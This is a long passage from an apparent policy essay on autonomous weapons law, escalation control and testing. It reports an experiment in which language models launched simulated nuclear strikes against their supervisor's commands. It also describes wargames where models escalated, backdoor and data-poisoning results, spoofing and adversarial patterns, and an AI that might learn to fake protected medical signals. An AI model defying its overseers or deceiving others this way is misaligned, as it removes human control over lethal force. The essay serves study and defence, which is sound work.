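| A fabric pattern that hides soldiers from a weapon's camera | Probably lawful, like camouflage |
| A false medical signal, then an attack that kills people | Perfidy if deceiving a machine counts |
| A false medical signal, then an attack that destroys only drones | Probably not perfidy, but still misuse of a protected signal |
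| Phantom civilians on a roof, which make a weapon call off its attack | Disputed; Kwik's first instinct is that it isn't human shielding, because no civilian is in danger |

The hardest cases involve patterns that mean nothing to a person. Radio noise might happen to make an enemy's AI falsely detect a medical convoy, and the sender may not know which label the noise produces. Under the 2026 article, the judgment would depend on what the sender knew and intended. If engineers tested the noise on a captured drone and saw the label "medical", they can't claim afterwards that they were only jamming.

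An AI might also discover the trick by itself. Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) summarises a warning by Kwik and Adriaan Wiese that programs defending military networks could learn to imitate the Red Cross, because doing so makes attackers stop. They don't claim that this has happened. An army can reduce the risk by stopping its systems from sending any known protected signal, which is an easy rule for a separate monitor to enforce. The monitor wouldn't catch noise that only the enemy's software classifies as protected.

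A side that fears deception must not respond by ignoring medical signals. A weapon can check a convoy's signal against another sensor or a register of medical vehicles, and refer any mismatch to a person. If no one answers, the weapon should not fire on the convoy, but that side may move its troops out of range.

### When a deceived weapon hits civilians

If a defender diverts an enemy weapon and it kills civilians, each side has a motive to call the other the attacker, because the attacker has the strictest duties. These include the duty to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Both sides must take constant care to spare civilians, whichever one is the attacker.

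The 2020 Oslo Manual, a set of rules drawn up by legal experts, makes a hacker who seizes a weapon responsible for what it then does. According to Kwik, a hacker who only partly interferes with a weapon is also responsible under the manual if they choose the new target, or intend the weapon to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. If the hacker only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the side that launched it keeps the duties of an attacker. Under the manual, it may be impossible to hold either side responsible while the two are still fighting for control.

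The lawyer William Boothby compares some countermeasures to a parry. A swordsman who knocks a blade aside isn't using it as his own weapon, even if it cuts a bystander. Boothby thinks the same is true of a defender who merely turns a missile away from its target.

Kwik argues that using a countermeasure is an attack, and gives the defender an attacker's duties, if the defender could reasonably foresee that it would kill people or destroy property. His main reason is that the side that launched the weapon may be unable to detect an invisible pattern until the weapon misfires, so if the defender had no duties either, nobody would be protecting civilians. Under this test, a backdoor is likely to count as an attack because its author chooses when to trigger it. Poisoned training data is less likely to count, since whoever poisoned it may not know where or when the enemy will use the weapon.

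Suppose a city's defenders spoof the navigation of an incoming attack drone. If they can't tell where it will come down, they have parried it. But if spoofed drones have landed on the same village on each of the past five nights, the defenders know that the next one will land there too. Kwik's test requires them to take the village into account, perhaps by sending the drones towards open fields or by using interceptors instead. Boothby's comparison would let them keep spoofing the drones as long as they weren't aiming at the village, though the duty of constant care might still stop them.

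Kwik's approach protects the villagers better. It holds the city under attack responsible only for diverting the drones, so it is less unfair than it might seem. The side that launched them must still monitor its weapons and protect them against countermeasures it can foresee and identify, and after five nights it also knows that its drones are landing on a village. If the launches and diversions continue, both sides share the blame.

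Defenders should record when they used a countermeasure, what they expected it to do and where the enemy weapon went. Without these records, neither side could easily prove whether a drone hit a village because of spoofing, a fault or a deliberate choice.

### Surrender to a machine

Feigning surrender is another standard example of perfidy. People who genuinely surrender need protection from machines as well as from other people. The law forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as that person doesn't fight on or try to escape, and it makes no exception for weapons that can't recognise the gesture.

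In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island in Kuwait surrendered to a small American drone by waving white cloths at it. The drone was directing a battleship's guns, and the surrender worked because sailors were watching its video. If an autonomous weapon loses its link, there may be nobody watching its video, and its software would have to distinguish a raised hand from a raised weapon.

The safest rule for a weapon that may attack only machines is to hold fire whenever it detects a person, whatever that person is doing. Detecting a person is easier than interpreting a gesture, and the rule also protects a driver who climbs out of a truck that the weapon had labelled uncrewed. Enemy soldiers could protect their vehicles by standing next to them, but weapons that people control could still attack them.

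A weapon that may attack people needs further safeguards. If soldiers might surrender in its area and it can't reliably recognise surrender, an operator should watch its camera feed, and the weapon should stop attacking people when the link fails. An army can make recognition easier by telling the enemy how to surrender to its drones, for example with leaflets that describe a signal. But a soldier who never saw the leaflet and raises his hands has the same protection. Some surrender signals will be false. A drone can wait to see whether a signal is real because it has no life to lose, although troops nearby may not be able to wait.

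A machine can't surrender in the legal sense, because the protection applies only to people. If an uncrewed boat stops its engines and broadcasts a surrender message, it remains a military objective, and the other side may still sink it. A navy might prefer to capture the boat and read its software. The enemy could exploit this by making the boat appear to shut down and then explode when sailors climb aboard. That is probably a lawful ruse, since an empty boat has no legal protection to feign. If the boat flew a white flag, the ruse would be unlawful, because the law separately forbids misusing a flag of truce. Either way, the navy should send a robot to inspect the boat before it sends sailors.

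## Limits on decisions that could widen a war

A weapon can follow every rule about targets and deception and still help to widen a war. It may attack something by mistake and provoke the victim's government, or exchange fire with another automated system faster than anyone can intervene. Software that advises commanders may also recommend force when a person would have waited. Experiments on drone losses provide some evidence about mistaken attacks, and experiments with chatbots provide evidence mostly about advice. There is much less evidence on exchanges of fire between machines.

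### A wrong attack

How a government reacts to an attack depends heavily on whether the target had people aboard. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Those incidents may have differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran games that differed only in which aircraft was shot down. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams had lost an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three had lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people aboard.

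None of the drone teams proposed a military strike, while all three of the other teams did. One drone team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes anyway, random assignment would have given exactly those three the crewed aircraft only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 US officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They chose milder responses after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, even when the crewed aircraft's pilot was rescued.

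The games have limits as evidence about autonomous weapons. All the players were on the American side, and they were preparing advice for a commander, without a politician's worries about voters. The games took place in 2017, according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), before Russia and Ukraine were losing drones every day. The attacker in the scenario was a hostile state, and nothing suggested that a machine had made a mistake. A government whose weapon attacks the wrong aircraft may call it an accident, but it could say the same after a deliberate attack, and the victim can't inspect the software.

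Restraint after a drone loss can also encourage more shootdowns. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that people were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. He said in a February 2026 talk on *The Remote Revolution*, described by Vercesi, that drones make confrontations more frequent, though generally less intense. If drones made incidents five times as common and each one a fifth as likely to start a war, the overall risk of war would not change.

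If a weapon mistakes a crewed aircraft for an uncrewed one and shoots it down, it kills people and makes retaliation much more likely. The standard of evidence for firing should therefore be strictest where a crewed aircraft from another state might be flying, even if the weapon is otherwise accurate.

### Two automated systems answering each other

Suppose two automated systems each answer an attack with slightly more force than they received. Let *F*₀ be the force of the opening strike, and let *a* and *b* be the multiples with which the two sides answer. After *n* round trips, the force is

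*F*ₙ = *F*₀ × (*ab*)ⁿ.

If each side responds with 10 percent more force than it was hit with, *a* and *b* are both 1.1, so force grows by a factor of 1.21 per round trip and about 45-fold after 20 round trips. If each round trip takes two seconds, an opening salvo of four missiles grows to about 180 in 40 seconds.

This can happen even if neither side's software is aggressive. Several players in Lin-Greenberg's games argued for a tit-for-tat reply. If both sides try to reply in kind but their sensors overestimate each blow by 10 percent, the result is the same 45-fold increase.

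One side can stop the growth without the other's agreement, because growth depends on *a* times *b*. If the enemy answers 10 percent harder, the exchange shrinks as long as the other side answers with less than 91 percent of what it received. The table compares this limit with others. In each case, only the side that receives the opening strike is limited, and the enemy keeps answering 10 percent harder.

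| Limit on one side | Force after 20 round trips, compared with the opening strike | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45 times | 40 seconds |
| Answer with at most 3 times the opening strike | 3 times from the limited side and 3.3 from the other | 40 seconds |
| Answer with 80 percent of the force received | 0.08 times | 40 seconds |
| Wait an extra 60 seconds before each answer | 45 times | About 21 minutes |
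| Ask a person before exceeding 1.5 times the opening strike | No further exchange if the person refuses; it stops at about 1.5 times | The software asks after 5 seconds |

A ceiling on the force of each reply keeps the strikes from growing even if only one side has it, because the enemy keeps answering strikes of the same size. But it doesn't end the exchange. If both sides keep firing at that level for ten minutes, they will together have used about 1,900 times the force of the opening strike. There should therefore also be a ceiling on the total force used.

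A delay doesn't change how much the exchange grows with each round trip. It helps only by giving people time to notice and stop it, so an army that adds a delay without assigning anyone to watch gains very little.

Requiring a person to approve each reply can end the exchange, provided that silence counts as a refusal and the person sometimes refuses. In the flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka and her colleagues, students followed a wrong recommendation about 65 percent of the time. If an operator wrongly approved replies at that rate, and each decision were independent, the operator would still have an 88 percent chance of refusing at least once in five decisions. The decisions probably wouldn't be independent, since an operator who has approved four replies has a reason to defend them by approving a fifth.

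The two-second round trip is the least realistic number in the model. It might suit guns at close range, jammers, or programs attacking each other's networks. But at the speed of a Shahed-type drone, 20 round trips between two forces 20 kilometres apart would take more than four hours. Armies also run out of missiles, and real commanders may answer a small attack with a huge one or with nothing. The model is therefore a better guide to what limits do than to how fast a real war would grow.

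CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a widespread worry about "flash wars", in which the speed of autonomous weapons causes unintended escalation. The most direct evidence comes from a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND described the work as exploratory. A wargame can show that experienced people find such escalation plausible, but it can't show how often two real systems would escalate this way, because the machines in the game behave as its designers expect.

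In RAND's wargame, players changed how autonomous their systems were in order to signal resolve. A threat is more believable if the person making it has given up the chance to back down, but this also removes people from the decision when a crisis is at its worst. RAND thought that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, an enemy who wanted to stop fighting might pull back some aircraft, and the software might register only that the remaining ones were easier to hit.

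### The stock-market crash of 2010

A fast feedback loop between programs has already occurred in financial markets. On 6 May 2010 American share prices, which had been falling all day, dropped a further 5 or 6 percent in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the two US market regulators published an account that September. An automated program was selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the share market. It was set to sell faster when trading volume rose. Volume rose, partly because high-speed trading programs were buying the contracts and quickly selling them to each other. In one 14-second period those programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

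A circuit breaker, an automatic halt to trading, helped stop the fall. The futures exchange's software detected that the next trades could move the price too far and paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too sharply.

Prices could collapse without any single program malfunctioning, and two air-defence systems could similarly escalate a conflict while each works as designed. The crash also shows that a very short interruption can break a loop that depends on speed.

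The comparison is much weaker as a guide to building a circuit breaker for war. All the traders in a futures contract use one exchange, which can halt everybody at once. No institution has that power over two opposing armies, so each can halt only its own weapons, and the enemy may attack during the pause. The five-second pause helped in 2010 because low prices attract buyers, but a pause in a battle doesn't bring in anyone with an interest in reversing it. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, which can't be done with a missile strike.

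An army can still build a one-sided circuit breaker if it separates defence from retaliation. When automatic fire passes a set level, its weapons would keep shooting down incoming drones and missiles but stop attacking the sites that launched them. The enemy then gains less from striking during the pause. Shooting down incoming drones also gives the enemy less reason to retaliate, if Lin-Greenberg's players are a guide.

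### Advice from language models

Bad advice can also lead commanders to escalate. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarise intelligence and suggest courses of action. Researchers have tested how readily these models choose force by having them play national leaders.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2024. In each game, copies of one model played eight fictional nations and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, over 14 simulated days. The researchers used three starting situations (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each simulation ten times. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, reported that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and that some used nuclear weapons. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings of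 its answers. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The models included GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Rivera's team had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. This comparison is better evidence about AI advice, because a commander needs to know whether the software would recommend more aggressive action than a human adviser would.

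Elbaum and Panter (2025) argued in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that users could fix much of the problem themselves. They repeated Rivera's neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran ten games for each change they tried. They scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. The average score was 6.37 before any changes.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
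| --- | --- | --- |
| Less randomness in the model's choices | 3.33 | 48% |
| 50 words of advice from research on escalation | Slightly lower | 8% |
| An instruction to think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to think about de-escalation also cut nuclear actions from about six across the ten games to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature. One small model in one scenario is weak evidence for that conclusion, as they partly acknowledge. Their games also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a lower score may mean the advice was better or just more timid. And the instruction works only while it stays in place. An officer who thinks the software is too cautious can delete those 50 words in a few seconds.

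In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, with 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

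At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of time from the rest of the story. Even so, a model that looks restrained in a test without a deadline may not stay restrained with one, and real crises often have deadlines.

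All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a severe action short of all-out war, and a rule that simulated accidents changed that action to all-out war. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident. Limits on force should therefore leave a gap between the most a system may do and the point at which a mistake becomes catastrophic.

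In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published a much larger test with a very different result. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model advised, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Threats of nuclear force were more common, at 8 to 22 percent.

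Both studies included GPT-5.2, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. Part of it comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model that used nuclear weapons on 2 percent of turns would use them in about 28 percent of games that long, but GPT-5.2 used them in 64 percent of its games. The rest of the gap probably comes from what the models were asked to do. Payne gave them an opponent, territory to lose, a winner at the end and, in some scenarios, a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, and "no escalation" was always an option.

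Their finding about consistency may matter more to a commander than the nuclear rate. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or attack more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of the time on average) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies, and Jensen and colleagues avoid calling it bias. They also had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with each other or change their own answers a week later. Still, an officer who asks once and gets a firm recommendation would have no way of knowing that asking again might produce the opposite.

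### From chatbots to fielded weapons

Experiments in which a language model bombs a fictional rival are relevant to weapons only when an army uses such a model to assign targets, recommend retaliation or set the limits that weapons follow. They provide almost no evidence about how a Bumblebee drone will behave, because its recognition software doesn't take into account its country's reputation or whether an enemy is bluffing.

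Even then, the army would be using a different system. Jensen and colleagues point out that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version they tested, and they want separate tests for each working system. These experiments also did not measure how a real commander responds to a model's recommendation. A cautious commander might ignore an aggressive recommendation, while a tired commander might accept it because its explanation is well written. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts Rivera's code to score the legal and moral risks of the targets that models choose. This brings it somewhat closer to weapons, but it is still a simulation of leaders at war.

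The experiments give a reason not to rely on written instructions as a control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Better reasoning didn't solve the problem. If a model must not be able to order an attack, the army should not connect it to anything that carries out attacks. Telling the model not to attack also helps, but it is a much weaker safeguard.

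### Choosing the limits

Limits on escalation can combine force ceilings, forbidden targets, pauses and decisions reserved for named people. Each of these has its own weakness, which an enemy will look for.

A limit has to apply to the whole force as well as to each weapon. Fifty uncrewed boats that may each fire four missiles can fire 200 in total without any boat exceeding its own limit. The software that directs the boats should count launches across all of them, and each boat needs a lower limit for when it loses contact. The limit on interception should be much higher than the limit on retaliation, because cheap decoys could use up a small number of permitted interceptions and leave a city undefended.

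Forbidden targets are those whose destruction could widen the war even if the attack were lawful and hit only its intended target. A sensible list would include anything on the territory of a state that isn't fighting, political leaders, and radars and satellites that warn of nuclear attack. The list is hard to apply because many military systems serve two purposes. A radar that guides conventional air defence may also be part of a nuclear warning network, an overlap that the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton calls entanglement. A government that loses such a radar could suspect that a nuclear strike is coming.

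An enemy who learns the list may put ordinary missile launchers beside a forbidden radar. The drafter can accept that risk and require a person to decide whether to attack those launchers, since the list binds only the machines. If the drafter writes the list as areas on a map, a separate monitor can enforce it.

The trigger for a pause should be something the system can count, such as the number of weapons released in a minute or the first shot across a border. Automatic retaliation should then stay off until a person turns it back on, because the exchange may resume if the pause ends by itself after a few minutes. An enemy could deliberately trigger pauses with small attacks, but this is usually acceptable because interception continues and the enemy avoids little more than automatic retaliation.

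Reserved decisions are the ones that no software may make, however good its record. They should include:

- firing first at another state's forces, or firing back across a border;
- attacking a state that isn't yet involved, including its uncrewed systems;
- using a new kind of force, such as attacking satellites;
- raising a ceiling, shortening a pause or giving weapons more autonomy during a crisis.

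The last item follows from RAND's wargame, in which players used autonomy settings as signals. An enemy may read a change of setting as a threat, so a technician or local commander shouldn't be able to make one alone. Another reason to reserve decisions that commit the state to a wider war is that they require political authority.

Each of these orders should name the office that decides, at least two deputies, the information they must see, and what happens if none of them answers, because "a human decides" is too vague. If nobody answers, a strike across a border should not go ahead. This rule gives an enemy a reason to attack the decision-makers or their communications, and a government may be tempted to respond by authorising strikes before a crisis. Adding backup communications and more deputies is safer.

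A state that always waits may lose aircraft and launchers it could have saved by striking first, and soldiers may die as a result. The case for waiting is strongest when the state can survive the first attack and still respond. Spreading out forces, protecting them and keeping some in reserve therefore make the limits easier to obey.

### Nuclear weapons

The case for human control is strongest for the decision to use nuclear weapons, because a mistake could kill millions of people and nobody could undo it. A state with missile submarines that are hard to find also has less need to act quickly. It can absorb an attack and still retaliate, so its leaders can wait for better information. A state with a few missiles at known sites has more reason to fear losing them, so it will find a requirement for human control harder to accept.

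On 16 November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't a treaty and has no means of verification, but it puts both governments on record. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some form of this commitment: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel, which doesn't officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea.

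The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a joint paper in 2022, the United States, Britain and France had also promised human involvement in all actions critical to informing that decision and carrying it out. The wider promise is better, because a president who decides in ten minutes depends almost entirely on what the warning system reports. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. If software had assessed the warning and passed only its conclusion to the leadership, a person would still have made the final decision, but with much less chance of finding the mistake.

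The term "human control" also doesn't specify which human must have control. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to act before it could send the orders. A government could call that human control, even though the officers might have almost no information beyond what the system gave them.

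The strategic argument for automating retaliation is that an enemy may doubt that a leader would order a nuclear strike after the country had already been destroyed, whereas a machine would launch automatically. Payne cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. But a system that retaliates reliably after a real attack will also retaliate reliably after a false alarm. Hidden submarines and protected communications make retaliation credible without that risk, though they are expensive.

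Conventional autonomous weapons can undermine human control over the use of nuclear weapons. If an autonomous drone destroys a nuclear early-warning radar, the other side's leaders will have to decide what the loss means with less information and perhaps only minutes to think. A ban on machines deciding to use nuclear weapons should therefore also bar autonomous weapons from attacking nuclear forces, their command posts and their warning systems. Because some of these sites also serve conventional forces, the ban will sometimes protect targets that an army badly wants to hit. A head of government could still order such an attack, but no officer should be able to delegate the decision to a weapon.

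## Testing against an enemy that adapts

Armies already test whether weapons hit their targets. With an autonomous weapon, they also have to test whether it stays within its limits when an enemy tries to make it break them. The patrol aircraft guarding a port, for example, could pass the first test by shooting down every listed drone it meets, yet fail the second by leaving its assigned area of sea when an enemy spoofs its navigation.

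Testers should define a breach before the trials start. For the patrol aircraft, breaches would include firing outside the box, staying armed after 01:00 and attacking an unlisted aircraft without approval, whether or not anyone got hurt. Testers should count missed targets separately, because a weapon could comply with every limit on firing by not firing at all.

### How many clean trials it takes

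Suppose a weapon breaks its limits in a proportion *p* of its uses. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a weapon completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if it fails once. The X-62A's 21 flights without a violation of the training rules support a bound of only about 13 percent per flight, and even that is generous, because engineers could change the AI between flights.

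Even with a low failure rate, at least one failure becomes likely over many uses. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, an army that uses 500 such weapons once each has a 39 percent chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). With 5,000 uses, the chance is over 99 percent.

Requiring a weapon to complete 3,000 trials without a failure can reject good weapons. One that fails once in 5,000 uses, five times better than the standard, has a 45 percent chance of failing at least once in those trials. Letting a supplier repeat the test makes it easier for a bad weapon to pass. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test by luck, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. The army should fix the number of attempts in advance and keep the results of the failed ones.

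The trials also have to be independent. If testers run 100 trials at each of 30 sites, and failures depend mostly on the site, the evidence is worth closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound rises to about 10 percent.

### When the enemy changes tactics

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks civilians once in 10,000 uses when military trucks travel alone, but once in five when they mix with civilian traffic. If every trial uses trucks travelling alone, the weapon will probably complete 3,000 trials without a failure. If the enemy then moves 30 percent of its trucks into civilian traffic, the failure rate rises to about 6 percent, or 60 times the bound. Another 3,000 trials with trucks travelling alone would not have revealed the problem.

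A clean test record in normal conditions does not support any particular estimate of how often a weapon will fail against an enemy, because the enemy will deliberately look for the conditions in which it fails. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on bringing civilian research into defence, goes further and concludes that testing a model only in normal conditions gives no evidence of how it will behave once an adversary is present. That is slightly too strong, since a weapon that attacks the wrong things on a quiet range is unlikely to do better under attack.

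The 39 percent figure also depends on the 500 weapons failing independently. Weapons with identical software have the same weaknesses, so an enemy who finds one weakness may be able to make most of the weapons fail on the same day. Feldman and colleagues recommend developing several different models for the same task. This would limit the damage from any one weakness, but each model would need its own trials.

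### From simulation to the front line

No single kind of test covers all of this, so an army needs several, starting with the cheapest and safest.

| Stage | What it catches | What it misses | How a failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Faulty rules and rare combinations of conditions | Whatever its builders left out | In logs, and testers can rerun the scene |
| Range trials | Faults in real sensors, radios and airframes | Real crowds and a real enemy | Range instruments record a breach |
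| Attack by a hostile test team | Weaknesses that an intelligent opponent can find | Methods the team lacks the time, skill or access to try | The team causes a breach and can repeat it |
| Limited fielding | Differences between the range and the battlefield | Rare failures, and tricks the enemy is saving | Strike video, wreckage and reports from people nearby |
| Monitoring and retesting | New enemy tactics, and faults that an update introduced | Errors that nobody records | Wrong attacks or doubtful matches become more common |

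Simulation can show that a weapon does its job but violates its limits. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) simulated a small drone that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marks it. They generated 215 versions of the mission by varying the drone's approach, how well the target was hidden, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. The drone was good at telling military from civilian objects and usually completed its mission, so it would have passed a test that counted only completed missions. But it often marked targets near bystanders, even in scenes rated as easy. They concluded that the drone should not be used where bystanders are likely.

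Their simulation can also help testers find the cause of a failure. They can replace the output of the drone's camera software with perfect information about where everything is. If the drone still marks a target beside a bystander, the fault is in its decision rules, and a better camera won't fix it.

The tests have to run through whole missions, because benchmarks based on a single response from a language model can miss risks that emerge over several turns, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. Software can also search automatically for scenes that make a weapon fail. According to the white paper on civilian research, this method is ready to transfer to defence, but jamming, spoofing and sensor denial are among the next steps. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that no simulation can measure whether a physical kill switch works or how well the hardware resists tampering.

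Range trials fill some of those gaps because they use the real weapon. At 20 trials a day, the full sample of 3,000 would take five months, which is too slow, so range trials are best used to check the simulation. Testers can run the same 100 scenes in both. If the simulation predicted two failures but the range produces ten, the thousands of simulated trials are much weaker evidence. Range trials also can't reproduce how families run for cover, because testers can't put real people in front of an armed drone and mannequins don't move that way.

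### Attack by a hostile test team

A red team plays the enemy in tests and tries to make the weapon break its limits by any means a real enemy might use. The team would test the patrol aircraft by looking for the gap that jamming opens in the port's defence.

DARPA's *SABER* programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build such a team for autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. Since at least 2014, researchers have known how to manipulate AI through its inputs. But DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) explains that they have mostly done so in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings. DARPA therefore considers the risks to AI on the battlefield "largely unknown". SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says nobody has a well-developed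 way to assess fielded systems for these weaknesses.

DARPA's publications on SABER describe plans more than findings. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, reported that four months of planning would come before a nine-month stage with four exercises, including repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team will get differing amounts of information about the systems, to measure how much that access helps. The team will also have to consider several sensors, since the ground vehicle carries cameras and lidar (a laser sensor) while the aircraft carries ordinary and thermal cameras. Both choices are sensible, because an enemy may start with no inside knowledge and learn a great deal from one captured weapon, and a pattern that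 fools a camera may not fool lidar.

The team should try at least three kinds of attack, which work in different ways.

**Altered appearance.** Recognition software learns which visual features tend to go with each label, so a small change to an object can make the software mislabel it without looking odd to a person. Many systems start from models that anyone can download. Feldman and colleagues point out that an enemy can search such a model at leisure for patterns that fool it. Adapting the model for military use changes only a small part of it, so the same patterns may still fool it.

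**Spoofed signals.** False data can make a weapon detect objects that don't exist or miss real ones. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tested a defence for systems that share what their sensors detect. The defence appears to have caught 46 to 87 percent of attacks that falsified one object and 77 to 94 percent of those that falsified three, depending on the kind of attack. A careful attacker would therefore falsify only one, which may be enough to draw a missile or hide a launcher.

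**Poisoned training data.** An attacker who can tamper with training can plant a backdoor that only a chosen trigger sets off. *DASH* (2025), which studies teams of people and machines, warns that attackers design backdoors to leave normal performance unchanged. Testers therefore won't find a backdoor unless one of their trials includes its trigger. A large training set doesn't offer much protection either. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. Their backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and image-recognition software may behave differently, but the result suggests that an attacker doesn't need to control a large share of the data.

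*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes government-run exercises in which expert teams try to compromise AI companies' systems, but says it is unclear how to test for data poisoned during a model's initial training. An army can't rely on finding a backdoor planted this way after training, so it should control who handles the training data and record where each item came from. *AI Integrity* also notes that cybersecurity teams usually lack experience with attacks on machine learning, while machine-learning specialists may not know how a hostile state operates, so a good hostile test team needs both kinds of expert.

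A hostile test can find weaknesses but can't measure a failure rate, because the team isn't sampling at random. If the team finds nothing in six weeks, a better team with seven weeks might still find something. Using two separate teams gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 12 ways to make the weapon break its limits, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second team has found half of what the first team found. If its 10 are also about half of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total, and the two teams have missed about four. The true number is probably higher, since both teams tend to find the easy ones.

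The army should report the number of breaches and how much effort each one took. A breach that needed the weapon's source code and two months of work is less urgent than one that needed a can of paint. After engineers fix a weakness, the team should attack again, because a repair may stop only the exact method the team used.

### Limited fielding, monitoring and retesting

An army can first use the weapon on a small scale, in a place where mistakes would harm few people, with a person approving each attack. When the person and the software disagree, the army can learn from the disagreement without carrying out the attack. But even 200 uses without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and the enemy may hold back its best tricks until the weapon is widely used.

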